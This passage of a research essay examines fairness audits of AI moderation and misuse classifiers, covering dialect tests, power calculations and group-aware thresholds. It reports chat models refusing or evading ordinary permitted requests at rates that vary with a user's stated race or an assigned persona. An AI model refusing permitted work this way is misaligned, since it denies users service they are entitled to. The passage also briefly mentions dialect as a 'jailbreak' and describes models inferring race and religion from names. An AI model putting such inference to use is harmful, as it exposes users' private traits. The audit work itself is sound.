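Hartmann and colleagues also checked some labels by rereading 928 apparent false positives from five commercial moderation services. Depending on the service, they considered roughly 2% to 13% of the texts hateful after all, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. That much disagreement could hide a difference of one percentage point between groups. Paired tests are less vulnerable because, if both versions of a text mean the same thing, the auditor needs only one label for the pair.

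Some apparent errors are disagreements about what the rule covers. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers on 3,728 short texts. All four models disagreed with the benchmark's label on 26 texts, although independent errors would have produced fewer than three such cases. In 24 of the 26, the models flagged text that insulted an individual or attacked people outside the protected groups, which the benchmark does not count as hate speech. Those flags would have been correct under a rule against all abuse.

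### Errors outside the review queue

Reviewers who see only flagged items can measure a classifier's precision, but a classifier can be equally precise for two groups and still have different false positive rates for them, as an earlier example showed.

If breaches are rare, an auditor can estimate a group's false positive rate without knowing exactly how many of its requests were harmless. Nearly all of them are, so the auditor can divide the false flags that reviewers confirmed by all the requests from that group. In the first example, with 100,000 requests and 100 breaches, this gives 0.999%, when the true rate is 1%. Missed breaches are much harder to count. The same classifier missed 10 breaches among 98,911 unflagged requests, so reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged requests, on average, to find one.

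An audit can also go wrong if it starts from items that another system has already flagged. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters that developers use to clean training data and three guardrail models, which check prompts and answers in use. It compared groups mentioned in the text, and the writers' own identities were unknown. The comparison used 72,659 sentences from web pages that at least one of the four filters had flagged. In this sample, the guardrail Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of sentences that mentioned cisgender people.

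One of the filters, a list of sexual words, had flagged 76.8% of the transgender sentences but only 48.5% of the cisgender ones. The guardrail may therefore have reacted to sexual vocabulary as well as to the mention of transgender people. The figures don't show how the guardrail treats ordinary sentences about either group.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two annotators to judge 500 sentences, and the annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged. This figure is not an estimate of how often flags are wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked whether the annotators would remove the text, not whether it broke the guardrail's own rules.

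### Errors too rare to compare

A good classifier makes few errors, which makes it hard to show that they fall unequally. Suppose an auditor wants to tell a false positive rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The number of harmless requests required from each group is then about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

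With *p*₁ = 0.005 and *p*₂ = 0.01, *n* is about 4,700. The auditor would expect about 23 false flags in one group and 47 in the other. If many of the requests come from the same few users, the sample has to be larger, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other.

A paired test may need fewer messages. Pairs in which the classifier flags both versions or neither don't show a difference between the dialects, so the test compares the number of messages flagged only in dialect with the number flagged only in standard English. In the best case, every message flagged in standard English is also flagged in dialect, and about 1,600 pairs are enough. If the flags on the two versions are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of messages needed.

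Real audits often have far smaller samples. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a published classifier that screens TikTok videos for content unsuitable for children. Only 200 of the 790 test clips were harmless, and of these, 142 were in Vietnamese, 46 in English and 12 in no language the software could identify. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 unidentified clips and 4 of the 46 English ones, a gap of 8 percentage points.

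We can learn almost nothing from that gap, because in Subasi and Chudziak's simulation the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they observed. That chance would have reached 80% only if the false positive rate for the unidentified clips had been 45% or more. An operator who reported "no significant difference" from such a test would be accurate, but would give readers little reason to believe that the groups face equal risk.

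They did find a difference earlier in the process, where they could also use the harmful clips. The classifier reads only the first 64 word fragments of a clip's speech and on-screen text, and Vietnamese splits into more fragments than English. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the median English clip. The missing text could include a harmful phrase, or context that makes an alarming phrase harmless, but nobody has shown that losing it changes any decision. An auditor could test this by raising the limit and seeing whether the flags change.

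### Changing how the writer sounds

The largest of these dialect tests concerns filters for image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,400 of them harmless and the rest harmful. A language model rewrote each prompt in five other varieties of English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. The rewriting changed the writer's apparent dialect and was meant to keep the requested picture the same.

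The open-source filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English. The rate was higher for Chicano English (43.8%) and African American English (32.4%), but lower for Jamaican English (8.0%). In one pair of prompts about a boy on a skateboard, the standard English version scored 0.05 and the African American English version scored 0.92, on a filter whose threshold is 0.5.

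A filter might perform worse on any unfamiliar text. To check this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts until a separate model scored the altered text as being as far from the original as the dialect version was. The table gives false positive rates for two filters. In standard English without typos, the rates were 15.6% for NSFW-T and 3.8% for LatentGuard, another filter from the research literature.

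| Variety of English | NSFW-T, dialect | NSFW-T, matched typos | LatentGuard, dialect | LatentGuard, matched typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 43.8% | 15.5% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| African American | 32.4% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 15.7% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 15.4% | 6.5% | 8.9% |

Typos barely affected NSFW-T, so general noise cannot explain its high flagging rates for Chicano and African American English. LatentGuard's flagging rate for harmless prompts more than doubled in African American English, but matched typos account for most of that rise. Kim and colleagues conclude that their control separates dialect bias from noise. On harmless prompts, that conclusion holds much better for NSFW-T than for LatentGuard.

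It is less certain that the pairs match. No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. On the researchers' similarity scale, harmless Chicano English prompts scored 0.61 against their originals, only slightly above the 0.56 for two different harmless prompts from the same category. Either the scale handles dialect poorly or the rewriting changed the content. When another model translated the prompts back into standard English, their meaning had hardly changed, which supports the first explanation. But the largest effect in the study was for the dialect with the weakest match, so native speakers should check those prompts before anyone relies on the exact figure.

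OpenAI's moderation service, the only commercial one in the study, flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in each variety. That rate is reassuringly low for image prompts, but it is little evidence of equality, because a test of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the rate for one dialect. The service's results varied more on harmful prompts, of which it caught 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

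LatentGuard showed the opposite pattern, catching 37.3% of harmful prompts in standard English and 52.4% in African American English. The extra flags were correct because the prompts were harmful, although Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging. The unfairness is that people who ask for harmful pictures in standard English are caught less often. Causal equal protection also forbids this, through its condition for breaching requests.

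The study also tested PromptGuard, a safeguard that alters the image instead of refusing the request. With PromptGuard, images strayed far from the request for about 20% of harmless prompts in standard English, compared with 40% to 50% in each of the five dialects. These included Indian English, which neither filter in the table had flagged more often than standard English. The measure is rough because an image can stray for reasons other than censorship. Still, an audit that counted only refusals would have missed the problem, just as it would have missed the hidden weakening of answers in the first version of Fable 5.

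The researchers attribute the dialect effect to too little dialect in the training data, and a retraining experiment supports this explanation. Their figures do not measure the risk for actual Chicano users, who may write most of their prompts in standard English.

### Stated identities and assigned personas

Users can also reveal their group by naming it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared this signal with dialect. They asked two language models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and varied the user's apparent group. In some versions the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user gave no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The refusals came from the models themselves, not from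 a separate classifier.

Of the two models, Qwen never refused, and Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. When users did not state a race, Gemma's refusal rates for African American English and standard English differed by only 0.6 points. Almost all of these "refusals" were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and only 38 of 1,743 were explicit refusals on policy grounds. Some of the evasions may have been confusion about a sentence fragment, although that would not explain why they depended on the user's race.

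In Haq and Saldías's counts, Gemma evaded 630 of the requests from the user who claimed to be Black, 116 of those in African American English, and 95 of those in standard English with no stated identity. These counts suggest that the big drop came from leaving out the sentence about race and job. Including that sentence increased evasions for white and Singaporean users as well. Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a kind of "jailbreak", a way around the model's safety training, but African American English led to slightly more evasions than standard English. Only the Singaporean English instruction, with 16 evasions, led to fewer.

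A misuse classifier could receive information about a user's group membership even when the request doesn't mention it. Anthropic's classifiers read stored memory together with the request, and memory may well include the user's religion or nationality. An operator could test whether this information raises the risk of a false flag by running the same harmless requests with and without that line of memory.

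In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) varied the persona given to the model rather than the user's own group. They asked 16 language models to classify texts as a certain kind of person would, for example a Muslim or a disabled person. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% with a Black persona, 12.3% with a white one and 4.2% with an able-bodied one. The high rate for the white persona suggests that the models were reacting to any mention of race, not only to minorities.

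The choice of model affected refusals far more than the persona did. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 32B refused none. Both are older models, and refusals fell sharply in later versions of Llama and Qwen but rose in later versions of Google's Gemma. A test of one model is therefore a poor basis for conclusions about AI in general. The study does not measure the risk that a Black or Muslim user faces, because anyone can request a persona.

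### Changing the group a message is about

Audits of hate-speech filters mostly vary which group a message is about, so their results apply to writers only to the extent that members of a group write about it more than others do. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw in 2024. In the raw results for one dataset of 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

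Such comparisons between groups assume that the labels are right and that each group's statements include a similar share of borderline cases. To avoid these assumptions, the researchers also swapped terms for minorities with terms for majority groups in about 35,000 otherwise identical sentences. Most minority terms raised the hate score, but for several groups the effect was small, and terms for Latin Americans often lowered it. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score at every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" added an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". How many flags these score changes cause depends on the threshold and on how many harmless messages score just below it.

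A swap test measures only the effect of the words the auditor swaps. Google's service had extreme false positive rates for statements about Muslims, but replacing the word "Muslim" barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words, such as "Islam", were responsible. An auditor who ran only the swap test might have missed how often the service wrongly flagged people writing about Islam.

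Wang and Song also compared identical sentences. They used 421 sentence templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, and inserted each of seven groups in turn. For every group *g* they calculated the excess error

Δ(*g*) = average over templates of [error for *g* − mean error for the other six groups].

Since only the name of the group changes, this is a fair estimate of the causal effect of the target's identity on these sentences.

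In the raw data, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Among otherwise identical sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8), and most other gaps disappeared. The gaps narrowed because 8 of the model's 13 false positives for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes only for some groups.

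Gaps that vanish in a test with identical sentences can still harm people. If members of a group use reclaimed slurs because they are members, the resulting false flags are part of the causal gap between them and other writers, and the test removes that part. The sample is also small, so a model that makes no mistakes on 96 harmless sentences could still have an actual false positive rate of about 3%.

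However, the model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' stated reasons may explain this difference. When a speaker couldn't stand "women like you", Hy4 described this as personal dislike of one individual, but when "trans people" replaced "women", it described the statement as an attack on a group. Hy4's reasons showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that it missed for women but got right for other groups.

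Wang and Song then added the benchmark's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which names sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Its gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition does not mention immigration status and the model applied it literally. An operator who rewrites a rule therefore needs to repeat the audit, even if the goal was only to clarify it.

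Chat models show a similar pattern when users ask them to write abuse. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, put 41 groups into 800 harmful requests. On average, the models refused most often when the target was transgender, Mexican or Jewish, and least often for targets such as men, women, Americans and Taoists. Because all the requests were harmful, the results measure missed harm and can't be used to measure false flags.

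### Biology and cybersecurity classifiers

None of these audits gives error rates by group for a biology or cybersecurity classifier. They cover hate speech, unsuitable images and videos, and refusals by chat models. Llama Guard, one of the guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues tested, also covers weapons, but its rates for each group combine all kinds of content. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an 85% fall in biology fallbacks, but that figure is for all users combined.

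The figures for dialect may not carry over to technical fields. A question about protein structure probably contains less dialect than a joke between friends, so style may matter less, while topic and account signals may matter more. But many scientists write English as a second language. A classifier trained mainly on native speakers' harmless questions could misjudge theirs, and tests of American dialects would not detect the problem.

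Outsiders could test for this because Anthropic tells users when a fallback occurs. They could need only about 200 questions from each group, rather than 4,700, if they chose harmless questions close to the boundary, where the classifier might flag 10% of those in native speakers' English and 20% of those in second-language English. The result would apply only to borderline questions. To estimate the difference in overall risk, researchers would need Anthropic's help to learn how often each group asks such questions and which account signals the classifier uses.

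## When group-aware thresholds are required and when they are wrong

Suppose an audit shows that speakers of a dialect face a higher risk of false flags because of how they write. The operator could retrain the classifier, or keep it and flag dialect texts only at a higher score. The second option is a group-aware threshold, a cut-off that depends on the user's group or on a stand-in for it, such as dialect. Di Bello and colleagues hold that fairness may require such a threshold, even though it openly uses a protected characteristic. But the same threshold can create unfairness where there was none, depending on why the group's scores are higher.

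### The argument for using membership

The argument has three premises:

1. Membership raises a group's risk of error along paths that do not pass through true status.
2. Nobody can remove this influence at its source without giving up valuable evidence.
3. An opposite adjustment would cancel it.

If all three conditions hold, a decision-maker who ignores group membership leaves innocent members at a higher risk because of their membership, so causal equal protection requires the adjustment.

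In the earlier example of the segregated city, witnesses wrongly identify 0.08% of innocent Black residents and 0.02% of innocent white residents. Di Bello and colleagues would have the court give such testimony less weight against a Black defendant. For example, if the court convicted one in five of the white defendants whom witnesses wrongly identify and one in twenty of the Black ones, innocent residents of both groups would face a 0.004% risk of wrongful conviction.

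Accuracy is also a reason to discount witness testimony against Black defendants. Suppose witnesses identify 80% of culprits of any race. They are then 4,000 times as likely to identify a guilty white resident as an innocent one, but only 1,000 times as likely to identify a guilty Black resident as an innocent one. The testimony is therefore weaker evidence against a Black defendant, and a jury that ignored race would give it too much weight.

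The discount makes race directly influence the verdict, which would violate diagnostic fairness, the interim principle of Di Bello and colleagues. They considered an exception for influences that correct other influences, but rejected it as ad hoc and chose to judge the total influence instead.

A toxicity filter could need a similar discount. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English through toxic-bert, an open-source classifier. The tweets in African American English had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the others, and the classifier flagged more of them at every threshold between the extremes. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and did not match them for meaning, so some of the difference may come from what people wrote about. An operator who could show that the dialect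 itself raised the scores would have the same reason to discount those scores as the court has to discount the testimony.

The second premise is harder to satisfy for a filter than for a court, because an operator can often change a classifier, whereas a court cannot end segregation. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained language models to detect toxic text. They compared false positive rates and the share of toxic texts caught between texts that mention religion and texts that don't, and took the larger of the two differences as the gap. When they trained one model repeatedly with different random starting values, its accuracy, averaged over toxic and harmless texts, stayed between 79% and 80%, but the gap ranged from 11 to 30 percentage points. An operator with such a model might halve the gap by training several versions and keeping the one with the smallest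 gap. On the larger of their two datasets, more training data generally kept reducing the gap after accuracy had stopped improving.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro also recommend adjusting decisions by group only when better inputs and more data are no longer an option. But retraining takes time, and users still receive false flags until it is finished. A group-aware threshold can therefore be justified until the retrained classifier is ready.

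### Three cases

The first and third premises are easier to test with numbers. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Non-members' harmless texts have an average score of 0, and their breaching texts have an average score of 2. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the harmless texts and 64% of the breaching ones.

In case one, members of a linguistic minority write in a dialect that adds 0.5 to the score of every text, harmless or not. In case two, the dialect adds 0.5 only to harmless texts.

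| | Threshold | Harmless texts flagged | Breaching texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 1.645 | 5% | 64% |
| Members, case one | 1.645 | 12.6% | 80% |
| Members, case one | 2.145 | 5% | 64% |
| Members, case two | 1.645 | 12.6% | 64% |
| Members, case two | 2.145 | 5% | 44% |

Case one most strongly supports a group-aware threshold. Raising the members' threshold by 0.5 exactly offsets the dialect's effect on their scores, so both of their error rates return to the level for non-members. The operator could equally subtract 0.5 from the score of every dialect text and keep a single threshold.

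In Kim and colleagues' tests of image filters, LatentGuard flagged both harmless and harmful prompts more often when they were written in African American English than in standard English. If the scores were normally distributed, both increases would correspond to a shift of about 0.38 standard deviations, so a single adjustment would roughly correct both.

The calculation for case one assumes that members always write in dialect. If they did so in only half of their texts, a threshold of about 1.945 for all members would bring their average false positive rate to 5%. But the classifier would flag 7.4% of their harmless dialect texts and 2.6% of their harmless texts in standard English. This threshold would still disadvantage members who write only in dialect, and it would give members who never use dialect an advantage they don't need. Setting the threshold by the dialect of each text would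 be better.

The third premise at least partly fails in case two. The higher threshold protects members' harmless texts, but the filter then catches 44% of their breaching texts instead of 64%. The eyewitness example has the same problem. Guilty people of either race were at the scene, so segregation adds testimony only against the innocent, and discounting the testimony also makes guilty Black defendants harder to convict.

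At a threshold of 1.645 the filter violates causal equal protection's condition for harmless texts, at 2.145 it violates the condition for breaching texts, and anywhere in between it violates both. The operator has to decide which inequality is worse. The principle began as a right of innocent defendants, which favours protecting harmless users first, especially if they can lose their account over a flag. But if the breaches are abuse that members send to one another, the higher threshold exposes other members to more of it.

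An operator cannot distinguish these two cases by auditing harmless texts alone. Ghimire's data, for example, include no texts known to be toxic. The operator therefore needs a sample of the group's real breaches before raising a threshold, and these are the hardest texts to find.

In case three, the dialect has no effect, but texts on a certain topic score 0.5 higher, whoever writes them. The topic accounts for 80% of members' texts and 20% of non-members' texts. These shares differ only because a large employer in that field happens to be in a region where many members live. The two groups are the same size. The classifier flags 12.6% of harmless texts on the topic and 5% of other harmless texts, so the false positive rates are 11.1% for members and 6.5% for non-members.

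An operator who saw only these two rates might equalize them by raising the members' threshold to about 1.94. A harmless text on the topic would then have a 7.5% risk of a flag if a member wrote it and 12.6% if a non-member did. For harmless texts on other topics, the risks would be 2.6% and 5%. Half of all texts are on the topic, and setting A to either value doesn't change that share. The risk was therefore 8.8% under both do(A=1) and do(A=0) before the change, but afterwards it is 5.1% under do(A=1) and 8.8% under do(A=0).

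A non-member who works for the same employer and asks the same question as a member could now rightly complain of unequal treatment. If the topic's higher scores are only classifier error, the operator can raise the threshold to 2.145 for everyone who writes about it. This lowers the risk to 5% for all harmless texts without using membership.

### Equalising both error rates

Hardt and colleagues developed a method that can equalise both error rates even in case two. It leaves the classifier unchanged and uses the classifier's scores, the users' groups and a sample of texts whose true status is known.

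The method uses a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate, the share of breaching texts flagged, on the vertical axis. To equalise both error rates, the operator has to put both groups at the same point on the graph.

In case one, the two curves coincide, and the thresholds 1.645 and 2.145 correspond to the same point on them. In case two, the members' curve is lower because their harmless and breaching texts score only 1.5 apart on average, compared with 2 for non-members' texts. The curves meet only at the ends, where the filter flags everything or nothing, so no useful pair of fixed thresholds can equalise both rates.

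The operator can equalize the groups' error rates by flagging some texts at random, which can put a group at any point between its curve and the diagonal line that represents pure guesswork. To match the members' rates of 5% and 44%, the operator could lower the non-members' threshold to 1.39, which would flag 8.2% of their harmless texts and 73% of their breaching texts. Canceling 39% of these flags at random would then reduce the rates to 5% and 44%. In the general method, each group can have two thresholds. The filter flags every text above the upper threshold, none below the lower one, and those in between with a fixed probability. (In this example, the upper threshold is infinitely high.) The operator chooses the combination of error rates with the lowest expected loss among those that all groups can reach.

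Random cancellation is a poor solution for most misuse filters. With fixed thresholds of 1.645 and 2.145, harmless users in both groups already faced a 5% risk of a false flag. Random cancellation doesn't reduce that risk, and it makes the filter miss about 200 more of every 1,000 breaches by non-members. Users could also resend a flagged text. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed more than three-quarters of the time.

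Equal risk cannot be the only aim, since a filter that flagged 1% of all texts at random would satisfy causal equal protection. Nilforoshan and colleagues similarly note that admitting college applicants at random satisfies several causal definitions of fairness.

Hardt and colleagues defend equalising error rates partly because it gives companies an incentive to improve their classifiers. A company that has to treat every group as badly as the one it classifies worst has a reason to improve its classifier for that group, whose members can't improve it themselves. In a study of 301,536 American credit scores, they estimated that a lender would keep 99.3% of its maximum profit with a single threshold that ignored race, 80.2% if it had to equalise both error rates between races, and 92.8% if it only had to give people who would repay an equal chance of a loan, whatever their race. For a misuse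 filter, the equivalent of this last rule is to equalise only the false positive rates, which needs no randomisation. The incentive is probably weaker for a filter, because a lender bears its own losses, while much of the harm from missed misuse falls on other people.

Baldini and colleagues applied the method to toxicity classifiers and found that it reduced the gaps with some loss of accuracy. They also tested a method that rescales the scores and lets the operator choose how much accuracy to give up. For one model, it reduced the gap for comments that mention religion from 18 to 8 percentage points. The gap for comments that mention Muslims fell from 20 to 11 points, but for comments that mention LGBT people it stayed at 15. These groups are defined by what the comments mention, so the results do not show that either method would protect Muslim or LGBT writers.

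*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) proposes passing some cases to another decision-maker. In case two, the filter could penalise members' texts that score above 2.145 and send those between 1.645 and 2.145 to human reviewers. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they and the filter would together penalise 5% of members' harmless texts and 64% of their breaching texts, the same rates as for non-members.

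However, reviewers would read 7.6% of members' harmless texts and none of the non-members'. The penalties would be equal, but members would suffer more delay and lose more privacy. Canetti and colleagues warn that equal error rates among the cases a system decides do not make the whole process fair. The operator can partly choose who bears the burden. In tests on COMPAS scores, the researchers tried deferring decisions only for white defendants, only for Black defendants, and for equal shares of both.

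### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, show that the most effective policy holds everyone to the same threshold of risk. Let *p* be the probability that a text breaches the rule, given everything the operator knows about it, and let *c* be the cost of a flag, measured in breaches prevented. Each flag then has an expected benefit of

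*p* − *c*.

The operator does best by flagging every text for which *p* is at least *c*, whoever wrote it. Raising the threshold for one group would let through texts worth flagging, and lowering it would flag texts that aren't.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives a version with separate costs for the two kinds of error. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best threshold is

cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a missed breach).

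If a missed breach is 27 times as bad as a false flag, for example, the operator should flag texts with a risk of at least 1/28, or about 3.6%.

This result is about risk, so it still allows group-aware thresholds on a classifier's raw score, which may imply different risks for different groups. Suppose 1% of texts in each group breach the rule. In case one, a score of 1.645 implies a 3.5% risk for a non-member's text but only 1.3% for a member's, whose text reaches 3.5% at a score of 2.145. Thresholds of 1.645 for non-members and 2.145 for members are therefore a single threshold on risk, and using 1.645 for everyone would hold members to a harsher standard. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) restates the result to allow for this. The best threshold for each group depends on what a score implies about the outcome in that group and on how bad each kind of error is, but not on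 how common each score is.

In case two, the same 3.5% standard puts the members' threshold at about 2.11, close to the 2.145 that equalises false positives. Much of the fall in detection therefore comes from the score being less informative for members, and an operator who cared only about limiting the total harm from errors would accept it too. But the two thresholds are this close only by chance. If the operator were more worried about missed breaches and set the non-members' threshold at 1, the same reasoning would put the members' threshold at 1.25. The false positive rates would then be 15.9% for non-members and 22.7% for members.

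The aims conflict directly when one group breaks the rule more often. Suppose that, in case one, 2% of members' texts are breaches, compared with 1% of non-members'. The 3.5% standard then puts the members' threshold at about 1.79, and the filter flags 9.8% of their harmless texts, nearly twice the rate for non-members. The operator has used membership to correct the score for dialect, and then to undo part of that correction because other members break the rule more often. The second use relies on profile evidence, like the statistic about Hmong people and opium. Causal equal protection requires the dialect correction but forbids using the profile, so it would keep the threshold at 2.145. The filter would then catch 64% of members' breaches instead of 76%.

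Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of equalising false positive rates, using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single risk threshold would detain 32% of the Black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime and 14% of the white ones. If these rates were equalised, released defendants would commit an estimated 7% more violent crime, and 14% of those detained would be people whom the single threshold would have released. These effects come from closing the whole observed gap. Causal equal protection requires closing only the causal gap, so the effects could be smaller if shared causes explain part of the difference.

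### When scores mean different things

The single-threshold result depends on accurate estimates of risk for every group, and real scores can be inaccurate for some groups. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that applied one threshold to these scores would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore recommend taking sex into account, and Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women.

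Causal equal protection supports this correction only if the same criminal record means something different for women. The score would then mislead about women, as a toxicity score can mislead about dialect. But if women reoffend less often than men and the record is equally informative for both, separate scores would increase a non-reoffending man's risk of a false flag because of what other men do. The reoffending rates at each score look the same under both explanations.

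Well-calibrated scores can also be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a place where 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a decision-maker detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The decision-maker uses detailed records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. Every score is correct on average, but only Black defendants are detained. A classifier could accidentally do something similar if it were so bad at telling texts in one language apart that it gave nearly all of them the same score. Fixing this requires improving the classifier for that language, because a different threshold would flag either nearly all of those texts or nearly none.

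The result also assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever it affects. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds. A false flag may also do more harm to people whose language few other services support. If it did them twice as much harm, their threshold in the earlier example would rise from 1/28 to 2/29, or about 7%. Unless their scores were too high to begin with, the higher threshold would give them a lower risk of false flags than other users, so the extra harm would have to be serious enough to outweigh causal equal protection.

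An operator may be unable to tell from data which of these situations applies. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two imaginary worlds, adapted here to a misuse filter. In the first, the text score depends only on whether a request breaks the rule, but the operator adds a point for members and subtracts one for non-members because members break the rule more often. In the second, the filter uses a single account trait, such as the number of automated requests sent. This trait determines the chance of a breach, and is higher among members only because of where they live.

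The scores, breaches and group memberships can have exactly the same statistics in both worlds. In either one, the operator could equalise the error rates by setting the members' threshold two points higher than the non-members'. If the operator has been adding points for membership, the higher threshold cancels them, and fairness requires it. If the filter relies on the account trait, the higher threshold would make membership affect people's risk of a false flag for the first time.

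### A short test

Leaving aside whether the law allows it, an operator can judge a group-aware threshold as follows.

- It is required if membership raises the risk of a false flag with true status held fixed, the operator cannot promptly remove the cause, and the new threshold evens out false flags without making the detection of breaches unequal. Case one meets these conditions.
- It is permitted if membership raises the risk but no threshold can equalise both kinds of error, as in case two. The operator then has to weigh the harm of false flags against the harm of missed breaches.
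- It is wrong if membership does not influence the risk, as in case three, or if the operator wants to flag a group more readily because its other members break the rule more often.

The operator should repeat the test whenever the classifier changes. In Baldini and colleagues' experiments, retraining the same model on the same data could nearly triple the gap, so a threshold that corrects the gap in one version may be too high or too low for the next.

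## Unknown membership, and corrections that do not need it

An operator can set a different threshold for each group only if it knows which group each user belongs to, and services rarely know a user's race or religion. Researchers often don't know either. Baldini and colleagues grouped comments by the topics mentioned in them, partly because they had no information about the commenters. An operator could ask users, guess from their names or writing, or ignore race and look only for the dialect.

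### Asking and guessing

Asking people which group they belong to gives the most reliable answers, but only from those who reply. Members of a persecuted religion may be the least willing to disclose it, and their answer would be stored alongside everything they have asked the system. People can also falsely claim to belong to a group to get the laxer threshold meant for it.

An operator who only wants to measure a gap can ask a few volunteers which groups they belong to. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had reported their race, age, religiosity and other characteristics in a survey. An operator could use that design to test whether a filter treats groups differently, but still wouldn't know which threshold to use for anyone outside the survey.

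The same researchers asked three language models to guess an author's characteristics from the text of a post. Claude guessed race correctly 79% of the time, the same as always answering "White" would. It was right for 96% of White authors, 22% of Hispanic authors and 17% of Black authors. It did no better at guessing how religious an author was than always giving the most common answer would. The other two models mostly declined to guess. A longer history of posts would probably reveal more, but using it would intrude more on privacy.

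Names reveal more about group membership than single posts do. The standard American method estimates a person's race from the racial distribution of their surname and the racial makeup of their area. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) used Florida voter records to test a version that also uses first and middle names. It correctly identified 67.0% of Black voters, while the language model Gemini 3.0 Flash, given the full name and area, identified 81.7%. In a sample of Lebanese voters, Gemini identified the religious sect of 66.5%, but the rate was 97.2% for Armenian Orthodox voters and 34.2% for Greek Catholics, whose names are less distinctive.

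The surname method mislabels Black and Hispanic voters as White more often in richer neighbourhoods, so a correction based on it would tend to miss Black users who live there. Language models nearly halved this effect for Black voters in three states but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters. Dasanaike also points out that using a commercial model sends people's names to an outside company. Models that run on the operator's own computers avoid this but are somewhat less accurate.

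The table shows what such recognition rates would achieve in the first case from the discussion of thresholds, where the filter wrongly flags 12.6% of members' harmless texts and 5% of other people's. A higher threshold lowers the rate to 5% for every member the operator recognises. The recognition rates for Black authors and voters are real, but the false positive rates are invented.

| Basis for recognising members | Members recognised | Members' harmless texts flagged |
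|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 12.6% |
| One post, read by Claude | 17% | 11.3% |
| Full name and area, standard method | 67% | 7.5% |
| Full name and area, read by Gemini | 82% | 6.4% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 5% |

### Dialect as a stand-in

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built a detector for African American English that later researchers have reused. They trained it on the demographics of the places people tweeted from, not on speakers' own judgements. It gives each tweet a probability for each of four categories, which *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) lists as African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic and other.

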